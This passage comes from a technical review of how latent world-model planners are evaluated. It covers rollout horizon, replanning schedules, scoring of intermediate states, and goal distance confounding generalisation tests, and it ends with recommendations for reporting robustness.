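The settings in the second and fourth rows use the same amount of computation, so the fourth row's 17-point gain comes from the longer rollout. The last row is not a fair comparison with the others because its planner gets the route from the expert's run.

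Lengthening the rollout can lower the success rate. In *ProWorld* (2026), a model with a different latent geometry succeeded 66% of the time with 3 predicted steps, 78% with 5, 74% with 10, 68% with 15 and 60% with 20. The paper attributes the decline to prediction errors that build up along the rollout. The best H therefore depends on the goal distance and the predictor's accuracy, and a value tuned on familiar scenes may be too long for scenes the model predicts less well.

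### Scoring a step that the agent never reaches

Vesessook and Yang studied the case where K is smaller than H and the agent may never reach the state that the goal cost scores.

Suppose a dot on a track starts at 0 and has to reach 2. At each step it can stay put or move one unit, and the model predicts its motion perfectly. The planner plans four steps ahead (H = 4), executes the first two (K = 2), then replans. The costs below are squared distances to the goal.

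| Plan | Moves | Positions | Cost at step 2 | Cost at step 4 | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 0, 0, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| R | +1, +1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

P passes through the goal at step 2 and has left it by step 4. If the search finds only P and Q, the planner picks Q because Q has the lower cost at step 4. It executes Q's first two moves, which leave the dot at 0, and then replans from the same position. It picks Q every time, so the dot never moves and the success rate is zero even with a perfect model.

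Scoring at step 2 selects P instead. The dot reaches the goal and the planner then replans, so P's last two moves never happen. If the search also finds R, the cost at step 4 is the same for R and Q, because both end at the goal. A running cost, which sums the cost over all steps, ranks R first.

Another remedy is to keep the deadline fixed. *LeHami* (2026) shortens the horizon as the episode goes on, so the planner plans only up to the time it should reach the goal. In the example, the planner would execute Q's first two moves and then plan two steps ahead, and the dot would arrive on time.

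Vesessook and Yang found the same kind of fault in LeWM-style models, whose representations were already usable. Scoring at step K repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and using running costs substantially repaired it on a wider set of standard tasks.

The mismatch can't occur when the planner executes its whole plan, as in *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which predicts five steps and executes all five. The main setup in *LePlanner* (2026) replans after one predictor step. Moving a model from the first schedule to the second without changing the score could make it look worse, even though it gets more feedback.

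Scoring earlier doesn't solve the problem when the agent must first move away from its goal, because a good plan may still look worse at step K than one that stays put. Vesessook and Yang tested this on TwoRoom Far Door, a held-out navigation task. Of the latent costs they tried, including a learned value estimate, the best reached 26.5% success. When the planner instead chose waypoints and a local controller moved the agent between them, success was between 78.8% and 92.7%.

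Retrieving the nearest recorded example was also a strong baseline on this task. Some of the gain from waypoints may therefore come from routes in the recordings, so the gain doesn't show that the world model can find a route by itself.

The result also depends on when the evaluator checks for success. Plan P succeeds if the dot only has to touch the goal, but fails if the dot has to be there at step 4. In *LeHami*'s tests, when any pass near the goal counted as success, the best of 300 random action sequences reached every goal with exact dynamics. Every model got a perfect score under this rule, so the scores couldn't be used to compare them.

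### How often the planner replans

Replanning can hide a poor plan by correcting it. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the released JEPA-WM with a search that scored either 320 candidates per plan or the released setting of 9,000. The planner either made one plan for the whole episode or replanned after each predictor step. Each result comes from 144 episodes.

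| Task | Search | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 61.8% | 89.6% |
| PointMaze | Released | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| PushT | Small | 12.5% | 36.1% |
| PushT | Released | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | Small | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Wall | Released | 73.6% | 87.5% |

On PushT, replanning added 24 points with the small search and less than one with the large search. On the navigation tasks, it helped with both searches. JEPA-WM beat DINO-WM on Wall under all four settings, but its lead ranged from 9 to 23 points.

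Yin and colleagues saw a similar difference between tasks. On Wall and PointMaze, DINO-WM and DDP-WM failed 179 of 600 episodes after the official planner's first plan and 33 after its third, so the same runs have a success rate of 70% or 94.5%, depending on which plan is scored. On PushT, DDP-WM's failures fell only from 23 to 19 of 150.

How often a controller replans can affect its success at pushing. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 16.8 when it replanned every four steps and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Part of the gain may come from additional search, because replanning at every step took 3.8 times as many searches per executed step as replanning every four. The experiments in this section differ in their models, planners and time limits, so they don't give a general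 rule.

If a model keeps its score in a changed scene under frequent replanning, the reason may be the new camera images more than the model's predictions. The score is still useful to someone who will run the robot with the same settings, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned dynamics that carry over. The same model could fail if the robot had to follow longer plans before replanning.

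### How a farther goal can pass for a distribution shift

In Wu and colleagues' tests, LeWM's success on its training block fell by 47 points when the goal was 50 steps away instead of 25. An evaluator who tests the training block at 25 steps and a new scene at 50 could therefore see the same drop even if the new scene had no effect on performance, and might report it as poor generalisation.

New tasks often take longer or are harder than the training tasks, so a test of generalisation can accidentally measure difficulty as well. Alrasheed and colleagues used sixteen Metaworld tasks, thirteen that their predictor had trained on and three that it had not. When their planner used the real simulator and targets were five steps away, it solved 97% of episodes on the training tasks and 70% on the new ones. At twenty steps, it solved 48% and 10%. The simulator had no training data, so the gaps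 of 27 and 38 points must come from the tasks themselves, but with a learned predictor they would look like a failure to generalise.

Goal distance also affects methods that don't roll out a model. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), GCIQL, a learned goal-reaching policy, solved 40% of PushT episodes at 25 steps, 25% at 50 and 7.5% at 75. So a short rollout isn't the only reason farther goals are harder.

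A larger D can also change which recordings supply the test. TwoRoom's 10,000 recordings are at most 101 frames long, so a goal exactly 100 steps after the start requires a full-length recording, and only 6,056 qualify. Singh found that these are the episodes in which the policy that collected the data ran out of time, and that it had reached its own target in only 91 of them. Their final frames serve as the goals, so the goals mostly show wherever the agent was when time ran out. If 100 steps is only a maximum, all 10,000 recordings qualify, and the test covers a different set of problems.

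The choice of goal can change the result substantially, even when the episodes are fixed. Singh tested the released LeWM weights twice on the same 50 episodes. They solved 84% with a goal 25 steps after the start, but 8% when the goal was the target the recorded agent had been trying to reach, despite having three times as many steps.

The time limit often changes with the distance to the goal. In the PushT tests of *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026), the agent gets 50 steps to reach a goal 25 steps away and 90 steps to reach one about 75 steps away. The limit is twice the recorded time in the first test and about 1.2 times in the second, so a lower score at the longer distance could reflect the tighter limit.

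An evaluator can separate novelty from distance by running the familiar and new scenes at the same goal distance D, with the same planner and time limit. Alrasheed and colleagues came close to this by keeping every target five steps ahead. The planner solved 82.3% of episodes on the thirteen training tasks, 98.8% on four close variants, such as closing a faucet instead of opening it, and 10.0% on four tasks with new objects or motions. The rollout was always long enough to reach the target, so goal distance can't explain the 10.0%. Unfamiliar dynamics are a plausible cause, but the new tasks may also be harder. Running the same planner on the real simulator would show how much harder.

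### What a report of robustness has to state

Two published tests can both use a "five-step" planner yet differ in most other ways. The table compares the usual LeWM test on PushT with the main goal-image test of Alrasheed and colleagues, with lengths in simulator steps.

| Setting | LeWM on PushT | Alrasheed and colleagues, Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Steps predicted (H) | 25 | 10 |
| Steps executed before replanning (K) | 25 | 2 |
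| State that the planner scores | The last predicted state | The predicted state closest to the goal |
| Goal distance (D) | 25 | About 32 to 106 |
| Step limit | 50 | 200 |
| Search for each plan | 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 100 candidates, 3 rounds |
| Start and goal | Two frames of one expert recording | A new episode, and the last frame of an expert's run of it |

Goal distance is hard to interpret without the planning horizon, H. One rollout of the LeWM planner is just long enough to reach its goal, while the other planner's goal is 3 to 10 rollouts away. Goal distance and horizon need to be in the same unit, since "five steps" covers 25 simulator steps in one test and 10 in the other.

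A report needs to give both K, the number of steps the agent executes before replanning, and the step at which the planner scores the predicted state, because together they determine whether the agent follows the plan as far as the scored state. Dividing the step limit by K gives the maximum number of plans per episode, which is 2 for LeWM and 100 for the other test. Without that number, the search budget per plan can be misleading. LeWM's planner scores 9,000 candidates per plan and the other planner scores 300, but over a full episode the totals are 18,000 and 30,000.

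A report should name the recordings used for starts and goals and the policy that made those recordings. It should also state whether the goal distance is exact or a maximum, and whether an episode counts as solved when the agent touches the goal or only if it is there at the end. Maes and colleagues make part of this easy because their platform takes the starting frames, goal distance and step limit as explicit inputs. Vesessook and Yang would also report whether the planner chooses raw actions or waypoints that another controller follows.

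Singh's three models rank differently at goal distances of 25 and 100 steps, so one test, even with all its settings reported, can't show that one model is more robust than another. That takes tests at two or more goal distances, with the unaltered scene tested at each.
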